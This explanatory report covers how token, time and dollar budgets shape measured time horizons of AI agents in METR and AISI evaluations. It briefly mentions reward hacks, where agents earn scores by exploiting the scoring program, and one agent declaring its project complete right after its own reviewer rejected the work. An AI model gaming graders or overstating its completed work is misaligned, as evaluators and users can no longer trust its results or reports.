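# Inference cost and compute budgets in measuring the time horizons of AI agents

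## What does a time horizon measure, and where does computing enter?

A time horizon measures an AI agent's ability in human working time. An agent here is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, to work through a task in many steps without human help. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds in about half its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. METR's chart of time horizons by model release date shows exponential growth, and researchers and journalists have relied heavily on it as evidence of how fast AI is advancing.

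Every step an agent takes uses computing, which costs money. The computing a trained model uses while it works is called inference compute, to distinguish it from the computing used to train it. Whoever runs the test has to decide how much inference compute one attempt may use. A longer horizon can therefore come from a better model or from a larger allowance per task, and a reader can't tell from the horizon alone how much each contributed.

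### From timed humans to a fitted curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. One of the longest, speeding up a Python program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics processor, takes eight hours. METR has since enlarged the collection to 228 tasks under the name Time Horizon 1.1. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), it contains 157 tasks from HCAST, a set of software and reasoning tasks; five research-engineering problems from RE-Bench; and 66 single actions that take under a minute. For METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant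 model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models again. The suite they used now includes tasks estimated to take humans far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which suits times that differ by multiples. For RE-Bench tasks, METR instead fixes the length at eight hours and sets the pass mark at the average score that people reach in seven to nine hours.

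Agents then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the 2025 paper. A program scores each attempt, and the analysts reduce the score to success or failure. Finally they fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities, to the successes and failures:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for a task, p(t) is the probability that the agent completes it, and h and β are fitted for each agent. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, the exponential becomes exp(0) = 1, and p is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β is the amount by which the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), fall with each doubling of human time.

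The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. At 80% the log-odds are ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is h × 2^(−1.39/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. With a slope this shallow, any change that doubles the odds of success at every task length, whether a better model or a bigger budget, multiplies the horizon by about 2.2.

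The assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of task length holds only in part. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) refits METR's data with a flexible curve and finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, while difficulty climbs steadily outside that range. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Gains from spending call for the same caution, because a small improvement in success can move the horizon a long way where the difficulty curve is flat.

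A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length, even when that length is close to its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

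### The human's time, the agent's time and the agent's cost

The t in the formula is human time. The fit does not use the agent's running time, so an agent with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions and often write a program in one go. METR doesn't publish exact running times because they vary greatly with the company that serves the model and with the agent's set-up.

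The agent's cost is a separate quantity. Two runs can last equally long but differ tenfold in price if one uses a more expensive model or runs several copies in parallel. A two-hour horizon doesn't indicate whether a success cost fifty cents or five hundred dollars. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports these quantities separately for the company's own research. Agents' estimated success rate on tasks that take humans two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, while the median researcher's daily use of agents reached $2,400 at list prices. Combining those two figures doesn't give a cost per task, because the second covers everything the researcher's agents did that day.

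The human times behind h are uncertain, which makes h uncertain too. They depend partly on who does the task. When Kwa and colleagues took real issues from one of METR's own code repositories, outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Nguyen and Fithian note that 29% of the tasks in the current suite have no valid human timing and use an expert's value instead. The human times also leave out failed attempts. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for these attempts raises the horizons by 28–47% but barely changes the doubling time.

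Humans also worked under a budget. METR paid its contractors for up to eight hours per task, and the payment scheme rewarded giving up early on tasks that looked unpromising. When Kwa and colleagues used the same method to compute a time horizon for the humans, they got about 1.5 hours. They think this figure is artificially low, largely because of the incentives. A budget can also make an agent's measured time horizon artificially low.

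METR also requires each step of a long task to depend on the last, as in debugging a system where every repair exposes a new fault. It does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people (or a thousand calls to a model) could do them at once. Enough money will buy any quantity of such separable work, so the restriction prevents a large volume of computing from being mistaken for a long horizon. It also keeps all the tasks self-contained, which METR (2026) notes as a limitation because most months-long human work requires collaboration.

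### Tokens, prices and scaffolds

Language models process text in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. The model reads input tokens, including the instructions, the results of its commands and its own earlier messages, and generates output tokens. Many recent models also generate reasoning tokens before the visible answer. Providers generally bill these as output, even when the customer never sees them. Prices are quoted per million tokens, and output costs several times as much as input because a model can process a long input in parallel but has to generate its output one token at a time.

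Agents use far more tokens than the length of their work suggests. A model retains nothing between calls, so the software sends it the whole record of the task at every step. Suppose that the instructions take 1,000 tokens and that each step adds 1,000 more, of which the model writes 400 and the tools return 600. The model reads 1,000 tokens on the first call, 2,000 on the second and 100,000 on the hundredth. Over a hundred steps, it reads 5.05 million tokens and writes 40,000. Doubling the number of steps to two hundred nearly quadruples the input, to 20.1 million tokens.

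At hypothetical prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the hundred-step run costs $10.50, and all but 40 cents of that is for input. Providers reduce this cost through caching, which means they store the processed form of text the model has already read and charge less to reuse it. If cached input costs a tenth of the normal price, the same run costs about $1.60, even though it uses the same number of tokens. Two agents can therefore rank differently under a token budget than under a dollar budget. A "five-million-token budget" is also unclear unless it specifies which tokens count. The run above would exhaust that budget if input counts, but would use less than 1% of it if only output does.

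The software that does this sending and fetching is the scaffold. It gives the model its tools, manages the record of the task and determines when a run ends. In the basic scaffold that Kwa and colleagues used for most models, the model writes one command, the scaffold executes it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or the run reaches a preset usage limit. In their alternative, Triframe, the model writes a plan for each action, proposes six possible commands and scores each twice, and the scaffold then executes the command with the highest average score. The model therefore takes fewer actions with the same number of tokens, though those actions may be better.

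A time horizon therefore describes a model together with its scaffold. METR picks a scaffold for each new model by testing on a separate set of practice tasks. When METR (2026) moved to the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, in part because GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed significant changes to the scaffold.

Scaffolds also have to work within the context window, the most text a model can take in during one call. A common solution is compaction, in which the scaffold replaces the earlier turns with a summary. In the hundred-step example, suppose the scaffold compacts the record after every twenty steps, down to the instructions and a 2,000-token summary. Total input falls from 5.05 million tokens to about 1.3 million, including the summarising calls. The run can also continue long after the full record would have overflowed the window. However, compaction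 loses detail, so an agent that no longer has the exact error message from step 12 may repeat the mistake at step 60.

### The horizon as a function of the budget

The published formula has no term for the budget. It treats h as a fixed property of the agent, although each success or failure used in the fit came from a run with a limited budget. The horizon is clearer written as h(m, B), where m is the model and B is the budget for one attempt, with the scaffold and the tasks held constant.

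The token budget is part of the definition of success. Let N be the number of tokens that an agent would use on a run if nothing stopped it. Under a budget B, the run succeeds only if the agent would have solved the task and N is no greater than B. Raising B can only add successes, as long as the agent does not know its budget and behaves the same at either budget. Once B exceeds what nearly every successful run needs, the success rate plateaus.

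A run that hits the limit before the agent has finished is called censored, the statistical term for an observation cut short. It shows that B was not enough on that attempt, but not whether a larger budget would have been. The usual analysis counts it as a failure. In the invented example below, one model makes ten attempts at each of five tasks, first with an ample budget and then with a small one.

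| Human time | Successes, ample budget | Runs stopped by small budget | Stopped runs that would have succeeded | Successes, small budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 min | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 hour | 7 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 hours | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 hours | 3 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 hours | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

A logistic fit puts the 50% horizon at 120 minutes for the ample-budget column and about 84 minutes for the last column. The model is the same in both, but five fewer successes in fifty runs shorten its measured horizon by 30%. The curve also becomes steeper, with β rising from 1.0 to 1.6, because the limit affects long tasks but not short ones. For the same reason, the 80% horizon is about 46 minutes under either budget. A tight budget can therefore make a model look much weaker at one reliability level and no different at another.

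Leaving the stopped runs out of the data makes the fitted horizon slightly too high, at about 127 minutes. Of the 21 stopped runs in the table, 16 would have failed anyway, so leaving them out removes more failures than successes. The sound remedy is to give the agent a larger budget and see whether more runs succeed. METR checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens, and Kwa and colleagues judged that their limits were high enough for success rates to plateau.

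Many failures have nothing to do with the limit. Kwa and colleagues read through 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 and found that in half of them the agent had abandoned the task too early. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two much longer runs in which agents had separate allowances of tokens, outside computing and hours, and could check all of them at any time. Both runs ended with less than half the money for model calls spent. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. A larger B would not help such a run unless someone told the agent to continue, as the testers for the PostTrainBench benchmark did manually each time GPT-5.5 stopped before its time was up.

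## What limits on tokens and time do published measurements set?

METR requires its token limits to be high enough for success rates to plateau. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI systems, has instead used fixed caps. Its earlier time horizons for cyber tasks used a cap of 2.5 million tokens. METR aims to measure what a model can do when tokens are plentiful, while results under a fixed cap show only what it can do with that allowance.

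### METR's plateau rule

METR chooses a scaffold using its practice tasks, then launches six independent runs on each task in the main suite, each with a token limit and a time limit. The scaffold may be ReAct (a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and commands), Triframe, or a commercial coding agent, either Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. After the runs, METR's staff check the token budget and look for reward hacks, which are runs where the agent earned its score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task.

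METR's account of this procedure doesn't state the token limit or the time limit. METR estimates that an evaluation of about 1,000 runs could theoretically finish in about one day, so it can't expect many runs to last much longer. In practice, evaluations take at least one to two weeks, but the delays METR describes come from broken infrastructure, faulty tasks and the review of suspicious runs.

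The rule suits a chart that covers several years of models. A cap that was ample for an old model might cut off a newer one that can work productively for longer, making progress appear to slow when it hadn't. But two models on the chart may not have used similar numbers of tokens. Suppose one model's success rate flattens at 1 million tokens and another's at 20 million. Both horizons are fair estimates of what the models can do, but part of the second model's longer horizon may come from using many more tokens.

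The token count at which performance plateaus also depends on what ends a run. In METR's basic scaffold, a run ends when the model submits an answer, so a larger limit would not have helped an agent that submitted a wrong answer after 300,000 tokens. A plateau in this scaffold shows that agents had enough tokens to submit an answer, but they might have solved more tasks if the scaffold had let them check the answer and try again.

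A time limit can make performance appear to plateau as the token limit rises. If the time limit stops most long runs at around 4 million tokens, raising the token limit from 5 million to 50 million will change the results very little, even if the agents were still making progress when they ran out of time. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) warn in the AISI paper *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that turn caps and timeouts can produce such plateaus. METR mentions a check on the token budget in its account, but no similar check on the time limit.

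A sufficient budget costs more for the longer tasks in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, since token use grows faster than the number of steps. Newsroom America reports that the update also includes more open-ended work. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The plateau rule is of little help in such a case, because a success rate that stays at zero is flat whether the task is beyond the model or merely needs a much larger budget.

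### How flat does a plateau have to be?

McFadyen and colleagues give the idea a numerical test. For each run, they record how many tokens the agent had used when it first reached its final score. A single set of runs with a high cap then gives the success rate y(B) at every smaller budget B, because y(B) is just the share of runs that had succeeded by that point. (For tasks with partial credit, they average the scores instead.) They compare the success rate at the cap with the rate at half the cap:

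g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

The result, g, is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, estimated from the last doubling. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as close to flat when g is below 1, which means the last doubling added less than about 0.3 percentage points (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.30).

This test is strict, and it is noisy when there are few runs. On TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, AISI ran each model five times on each of 86 tasks under two feedback conditions, for 430 runs per condition. One success in the second half of the budget adds 0.23 points and gives a g of about 0.8, which counts as flat, but a second raises g to about 1.5, which counts as still rising. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, AISI used only 12 problems, or 60 runs per condition, so a single late success gives a g of 5.5.

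The measured gain also depends on how much the budget increases. Raising the TerminalBench budget by 37%, from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens, added only 1.3 percentage points on average, and McFadyen and colleagues conclude that there is little headroom beyond the usual budgets. By their own test, however, all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. The two findings are compatible because the budget increase was small, and a gain of 1.3 points at that scale amounts to roughly 9 points per tenfold increase.

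If an agent succeeds on 50% of tasks of a given length and its slope β is 0.6, the value implied by Kwa and colleagues' horizons, a rise of one percentage point in its success rate at that length increases its time horizon by about 5%. A rise of nine points increases it by about 50%. A reported plateau in success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rate of improvement that remained and the range of budgets that the evaluators tried.

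### AISI's fixed caps

In the same paper, AISI fixed the budget for each benchmark in advance and counted input, output and reasoning tokens together. It left out only the tokens used by separate models that judged the answers. The caps vary with the complexity of the tasks:

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Cap per run |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answers expert-level questions across many subjects | 5 million |
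| HealthBench | Responds to difficult medical conversations | 10 million |
| TerminalBench | Carries out tasks on a command line | 10 million |
| FrontierMath | Solves advanced mathematics problems with code | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Solves real software engineering problems | 30 million |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | Finds a hidden string by breaking into a system | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | Attacks a simulated network in 32 steps | 100 million |

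The last two caps, 50 million and 100 million tokens, are 20 and 40 times the 2.5 million-token cap AISI used for its earlier cyber time horizons. All ten models tested on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, so the earlier cap was probably well below the point where performance levels off.

The agent in the previous section's example adds 1,000 tokens to its record at each step. If the 2.5-million-token cap counts input and the scaffold never compacts the record, this agent runs out of tokens during its seventieth step. A 50-million-token cap is twenty times larger but lets the agent complete only four and a half times as many steps, 315 in total.

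Compaction considerably changes how many steps a token cap allows. In its main experiment, AISI compacted the record whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. With that setting and a 2,000-token summary, the same agent could take about 750 steps on 50 million tokens. Two evaluations with the same token cap can therefore allow very different amounts of work, so the cap is hard to interpret without the compaction setting.

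AISI's runs had limits besides the cap. The model could use at most 16,000 reasoning tokens per call. McFadyen and colleagues chose this level because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks there. The model could submit up to 999 answers, but a separate model ended the run if it judged three or more consecutive submissions to be equivalent, which prevented the agent from using up its budget by repeating itself. In one of the two conditions, the agent learned whether each answer was correct, and the run stopped at the first correct one.

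These rules make AISI's agents more likely to use a large budget than agents in METR's basic scaffold. After a wrong answer, an AISI agent receives a prompt to refine the answer or try a different approach, so it keeps using tokens, whereas a METR agent's run ends. The same model's performance could therefore plateau at a few million tokens in METR's set-up but still be improving at 50 million in AISI's.

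The appropriate budget depends partly on whose use of the model the evaluator is assessing. McFadyen and colleagues argue that results at high budgets indicate what well-resourced actors could achieve, while results at low budgets show what people with less money could. Both matter for assessing cyber risk. A single horizon measured with a 2.5-million-token cap may be a reasonable guide to cheap attacks but not to what a state could do with the same model.

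### Limits on turns and hours

Other evaluations limit turns or elapsed time. A turn is one call to the model together with the scaffold's response, such as the output of a command. SWE-Bench Pro evaluations typically allow up to 250 turns, which McFadyen and colleagues convert to about 16 million total tokens. That averages 64,000 tokens per turn, far more than a model normally writes in one reply, so most of them are presumably the agent's own record, sent again each turn. With AISI's compaction setting, the agent in the example would also use about 16 million tokens over 250 turns, but would write only 100,000 of them.

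A turn limit favours agents that do a lot in each turn. One model may write a complete script and run its tests in a single command, while another opens one file at a time. The second may use fewer tokens overall and still run out of turns first. Scaffolds also differ in how much they do per action. Triframe makes many model calls to choose each action, so a limit on actions would constrain it less than a limit on tokens would.

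TerminalBench evaluations typically set a time limit of up to 3.3 hours. McFadyen and colleagues convert this to about 7.3 million total tokens, or 2.2 million per hour. For both benchmarks, they counted how many tokens the agent had used in their own runs by the time it reached the published limit. The conversions therefore depend on the models, scaffold and serving speeds in AISI's runs, and they use them only as reference points.

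McFadyen and colleagues put typical budgets at 932,000 to 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 473,000 to 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. Two published scores on the same benchmark may therefore come from budgets that differ by a factor of about 8 for TerminalBench and up to 34 for SWE-Bench Pro.

A time limit is really a token limit that varies with serving speed. If L is the time limit, W is the time the agent spends waiting for its commands to finish and r is the number of tokens it processes per hour while the model is working, the effective token budget is roughly

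B = r × (L − W)

The rate r depends on the provider's hardware and how busy it is, and it changes during a run because the record that the agent rereads keeps growing. An agent that trains a small model or runs a slow set of tests has a larger W, so it gets fewer tokens from the same number of hours. A provider that serves the model twice as fast might let the agent take twice as many steps, which nearly quadruples the tokens it uses if there is no compaction. The same 3.3 hours could therefore be ample with one provider and restrictive with another for the same model.

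This variation is also why METR doesn't report exact running times. For open-source models, METR needs a provider that runs the model correctly and reliably and, because many of its tasks are private, keeps no data, so it can't simply choose the fastest one. The variation in running times also affects any time limit on those runs.

AISI largely removed the effect of serving speed from its results. It set a 90-minute timeout on each call to the model but repeated any run that reached it, so no run in the final data failed because a reply took too long. Agents could still run out of tokens.

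Published token limits don't always make clear whether they include input tokens. McFadyen and colleagues describe the usual budget for Humanity's Last Exam as 64,000 total tokens in one place and 64,000 output tokens in another. The difference hardly matters when a model reads a short question and answers it once, but it would matter in a run of 250 turns.

METR has also set a limit in dollars. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR allowed agents up to $10,000 per run on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The limit covered both running the agents and the computing for their experiments. A token cap would not have limited the cost of the experiments, which can be substantial when each one means training a model. However, the number of tokens a dollar limit allows changes with prices and caching. At the previous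 section's hypothetical prices, $10,000 would pay for about 950 of the hundred-step runs without caching and about 6,000 with it.

### Which measurements can be compared?

The table below lists METR's horizon measurements alongside the closest AISI tests. The AISI results are average scores at each token budget, with no success threshold like the one used for a time horizon.

| Measurement | Success threshold | Runs per task | Budget per run | Kind of limit |
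|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, original horizons | 50% and 80% | About 8 | High enough for success to plateau | Tokens |
| METR, Time Horizon 1.1 | 50% and 80% | 6 | Checked for sufficiency after the runs | Tokens and time |
| McFadyen and colleagues, TerminalBench | None: average success rate | 5 per feedback condition | 10 million | All tokens |
| McFadyen and colleagues, SWE-Bench Pro | None: average success rate | 5 per feedback condition | 30 million | All tokens |
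| McFadyen and colleagues, capture-the-flag | None: average success rate | 5 | 50 million | All tokens |
| McFadyen and colleagues, The Last Ones | None: share of 32 steps completed | 5 | 100 million | All tokens |

Within Time Horizon 1.1, one can reasonably compare models' 50% horizons, or their 80% horizons, as estimates of what the models can do with enough tokens, but these comparisons are not at equal cost. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite, and a larger token budget would not make up for a shortage of long enough tasks.

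Comparisons between the original horizons and Time Horizon 1.1 are rougher, because METR changed both the tasks and the software that runs them. METR remeasured 14 models, and the new estimates generally fell within the confidence intervals of the old ones. The new software is Inspect, an evaluation framework that AISI developed. AISI also uses Inspect, but the two organisations' agents do not necessarily have the same budget, number of submissions or compaction setting.

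AISI's benchmark results allow a stricter comparison between models, because readers can compare all six at any chosen token count on each of the five non-cyber benchmarks, with the same scaffold and the same rules for submitting answers. The scores are harder to compare with other organisations' results on the same benchmarks, because AISI used at most 100 tasks from each and much larger budgets than usual.

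METR's horizons and AISI's earlier cyber horizons are the hardest figures to compare, because both the tasks and the budgets differ. A model with a shorter horizon on AISI's tasks might be weaker at cyber work, or it might have reached the cap of 2.5 million tokens before it finished. Finding out which would require rerunning the same cyber tasks with a higher cap.

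## How far does the measured horizon rise with a larger token budget?

A twentyfold increase in the token budget makes the measured time horizon on AISI's cyber tasks six or seven times as long. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, compares 80% horizons under the old cap of 2.5 million tokens with those at 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The frontier horizon, which AISI estimates with a trend line through the strongest models, rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

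### The exponent behind AISI's two horizons

Both results come from AISI's narrow cyber suite, a set of self-contained exercises in skills such as reverse engineering (working out how a program behaves without its source code) and web exploitation. For each token budget, AISI counted only the successes the agent reached within that budget, then fitted a logistic curve. This method may overstate the gap somewhat, because an agent that knew it had only 2.5 million tokens might have used them more sparingly.

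Suppose the horizon follows a power law in the budget, with h proportional to B^a. The frontier figures then give

a = ln(14/2) / ln(50/2.5) = ln 7 / ln 20 ≈ 0.65

With an exponent of 0.65, each doubling of the token budget lengthens the horizon by about 57%, and a horizon ten times as long needs about 35 times the tokens. The single model's rise from 40 minutes to 4 hours gives a slightly lower exponent of 0.6, so a horizon ten times as long needs about 47 times the tokens.

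The logistic curve shows where such an exponent could come from. Suppose that each doubling of the budget raises the log-odds of success by α at every task length, while each doubling of task length lowers them by β:

log-odds = c + α log₂ B − β log₂ t

If we fix the success rate at 80% and solve for t, the horizon is proportional to B^(α/β). An exponent of 0.65 means that doubling the token budget offsets about two thirds of the difficulty that doubling the task's length adds.

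Real caps act less evenly than this because they stop runs on long tasks first. In the invented example earlier, a small budget shortened the 50% horizon but didn't change the 80% horizon. AISI's 80% horizon rose sevenfold, so the 2.5-million-token cap must have been stopping runs on tasks only a few hours long that the agents would usually have solved.

The 14-hour figure is much less certain than the 2-hour one. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), so a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task AISI tested. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few of those have human timings. AISI also wrote in May that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were so high that horizons became "impossible to calculate". If a model never fails, an ordinary logistic fit keeps improving as the estimated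 horizon grows, so it never settles on a value. The July analysis uses a penalised fit, which discourages extreme values and so gives a finite horizon, but the result depends partly on the strength of the penalty.

The frontier horizon of 2 hours at a cap of 2.5 million tokens looks low, given that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt within the same cap, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so on five of them. The figure may be low because it is a point on a trend line, and both models were well above AISI's earlier trend.

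AISI's simulated corporate network attack, The Last Ones, provides a rough check from outside the suite. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Extending the power law from 14 hours to 20 gives a budget of about 87 million tokens for 80% success. With up to 100 million tokens, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million. For this one task, the predicted budget is, if anything, a little too low.

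*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports a similar increase on a separate set of cyber tasks. Rerunning GPT-5.3 Codex's failures with 10 million tokens raised its horizon at 50% success from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, a factor of 3.4. But rerunning only the failures gives the model a second attempt as well as a larger budget. If attempts were independent and the slope β were 0.6, a second attempt at the old budget would multiply the 50% horizon by about 2.8. Attempts at the same task are not fully independent, so retrying has a smaller effect than this, but it could still account for much of the increase.

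### Do the gains slow down?

AISI had first reported gains at these budgets in March, in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular. Each ran agents on its own private tasks, AISI with a limit of 50 million total tokens and Irregular with a limit of 1,000 turns. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. They made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow.

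AISI found that the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. In its example, a model's success rate rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling. Gaining those 5.4 points takes 2 million more tokens when the budget starts at 2 million, but 25 million more when it starts at 25 million. The gain per additional token therefore falls as the budget grows, even though success rate plotted against the logarithm of the budget is a straight line.

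The same pattern appeared on AISI's two cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to attack in many steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and AISI saw no plateau.

The line can't stay straight forever, since no success rate exceeds 100%, and many models stop improving long before they reach that limit. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that performance levels off past some number of tokens for models from every release period, although that number has grown over time. An exponent measured between 2.5 and 50 million tokens is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would perform with a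 billion.

### The fewest tokens that a task needs

The July analysis also compares the time a task takes a person with the tokens an agent needs to complete it. For each task, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens among all the agents it had observed. The data cover 211 of METR's software tasks, attempted by 20 models, and 78 cyber tasks, attempted by 11 models. In both groups, the minimum number of tokens rises as a power of the human time, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. When a task takes a person ten times as long, the minimum is therefore about 5 to 10 times as high.

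This minimum rises by far less than the 35-fold increase in budget needed to make the 80% horizon ten times longer. A task's minimum comes from its luckiest or most skilful run, perhaps one in which the agent guessed the right approach at once. For 80% success, the budget has to be large enough for most runs, including those in which the agent spends an hour on a wrong approach and has to backtrack. Longer tasks also give the agent more chances to go wrong.

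In a simple model, the token budget for roughly 80% success can grow faster with task length than the tokens needed for one successful try. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour's worth of human work without a fatal mistake, and has to start again after any such mistake. It completes a 2-hour task on the first try with probability 0.9², or 81%, so a budget for one try is enough. For a 14-hour task, the probability is 0.9¹⁴, or 23%, and the agent needs about six tries for a 79% chance of at least one success. If tokens per try grow in proportion to task length, the longer task needs 7 times as many tokens for one successful try, but about 42 times the budget for roughly 80% success. AISI's figures show a smaller increase, 20-fold, which makes sense because agents can often repair a mistake without starting again.

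The minimum is also taken across many models, while a horizon describes one model or the current frontier. It exists only for tasks that some agent solved, which probably makes the relationship look shallower, because the long tasks left out might have needed very large budgets. Short tasks create a bias in the other direction, making the relationship look steeper. More models solve them, so AISI has more successful runs to choose from and is more likely to find one that used unusually few tokens.

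An exponent of 1 or less is lower than one might expect from how agents use tokens. Without compaction, doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the input, so if AISI's counts include input tokens, the most token-efficient runs on long tasks must take fewer steps per human hour than on short tasks, keep their records short, or both. The exponent also doesn't fit AISI's own round numbers, which are that a task of one human minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions. With an exponent of 1, a minimum of 5,000 tokens for a one-minute task would rise 60-fold to 300,000 for an hour-long task, and reach 12 million for a 40-hour week. The round numbers may describe typical token use, which is much higher than the minimum. AISI describes the paper behind the power law as forthcoming, so readers can't yet check.

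*Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks* separates two reasons why agents' spending rises. Agents may take on work that would also take a human longer, or they may spend more relative to the human cost of the same work. AISI's minimum is evidence of the first reason. Even an agent that wasted no tokens would need more of them for a 10-hour task than for a 1-hour task, so under a fixed cap some tasks will be too long for it to finish, however capable it is.

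### Budget curves on seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues tested whether the gains extend beyond cyber tasks, using the caps and feedback conditions described earlier. They ran six models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) in a ReAct scaffold on five non-cyber benchmarks. The models had a command line and Python for TerminalBench, SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath, but no tools for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. The researchers also included AISI's earlier runs on two cyber benchmarks, which tested ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and five models on The Last Ones.

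On the non-cyber benchmarks, they compared performance at the cap with performance at the budget evaluators usually allow. Where that budget is a range, the comparison uses its upper end. The last column below puts the gains on a common scale by spreading each one evenly over the logarithm of the budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Increase | Average gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase |
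|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 10× | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 78× | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4× | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9× | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 625× | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's gain looks almost as small as SWE-Bench Pro's mainly because its budget rose so little. On the common scale, its gain is close to FrontierMath's. HealthBench is the clearest case of a real plateau. All six models had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget 625 times larger added almost nothing.

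The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the subset has only 12 problems, so the average gain amounts to about one and a half problems. The gain also varied widely between models, by ±11.0 points. The two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. Some of these public problems may also have been in the newer models' training data. Humanity's Last Exam has 100 questions, and the gain there varied by a similar amount, ±10.4 points.

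The scoring rule also slightly inflates results at large budgets. It scores each run on its best submission, even if the agent later replaces a right answer with a wrong one, so the curves cannot fall as the budget grows. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or only the last submission in the condition without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks.

### How a 25% gain fits with gains of about one point

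In the July analysis, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. The table above shows gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points on the same two benchmarks. These results can both be right because they cover different parts of the curves. The range from 1 million to 10 million tokens lies mostly below the upper ends of the usual budgets (7.3 million and 16 million), where the curves are steeper.

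The 25% is also almost certainly a relative increase. AISI gives a corresponding figure of about 22% for mathematics and academic questions. FrontierMath gained only 11.7 percentage points between 1 and 10 million tokens, and Humanity's Last Exam gained only 11.9 over a much wider range, so neither could have gained 22 points. FrontierMath's 11.7-point rise to an average final score of 62.5% is a relative increase of 23%, close to AISI's figure. The two software benchmarks ended at about 66% on average, so if they gained 25% in relative terms, they started at about 53% and gained about 13 points.

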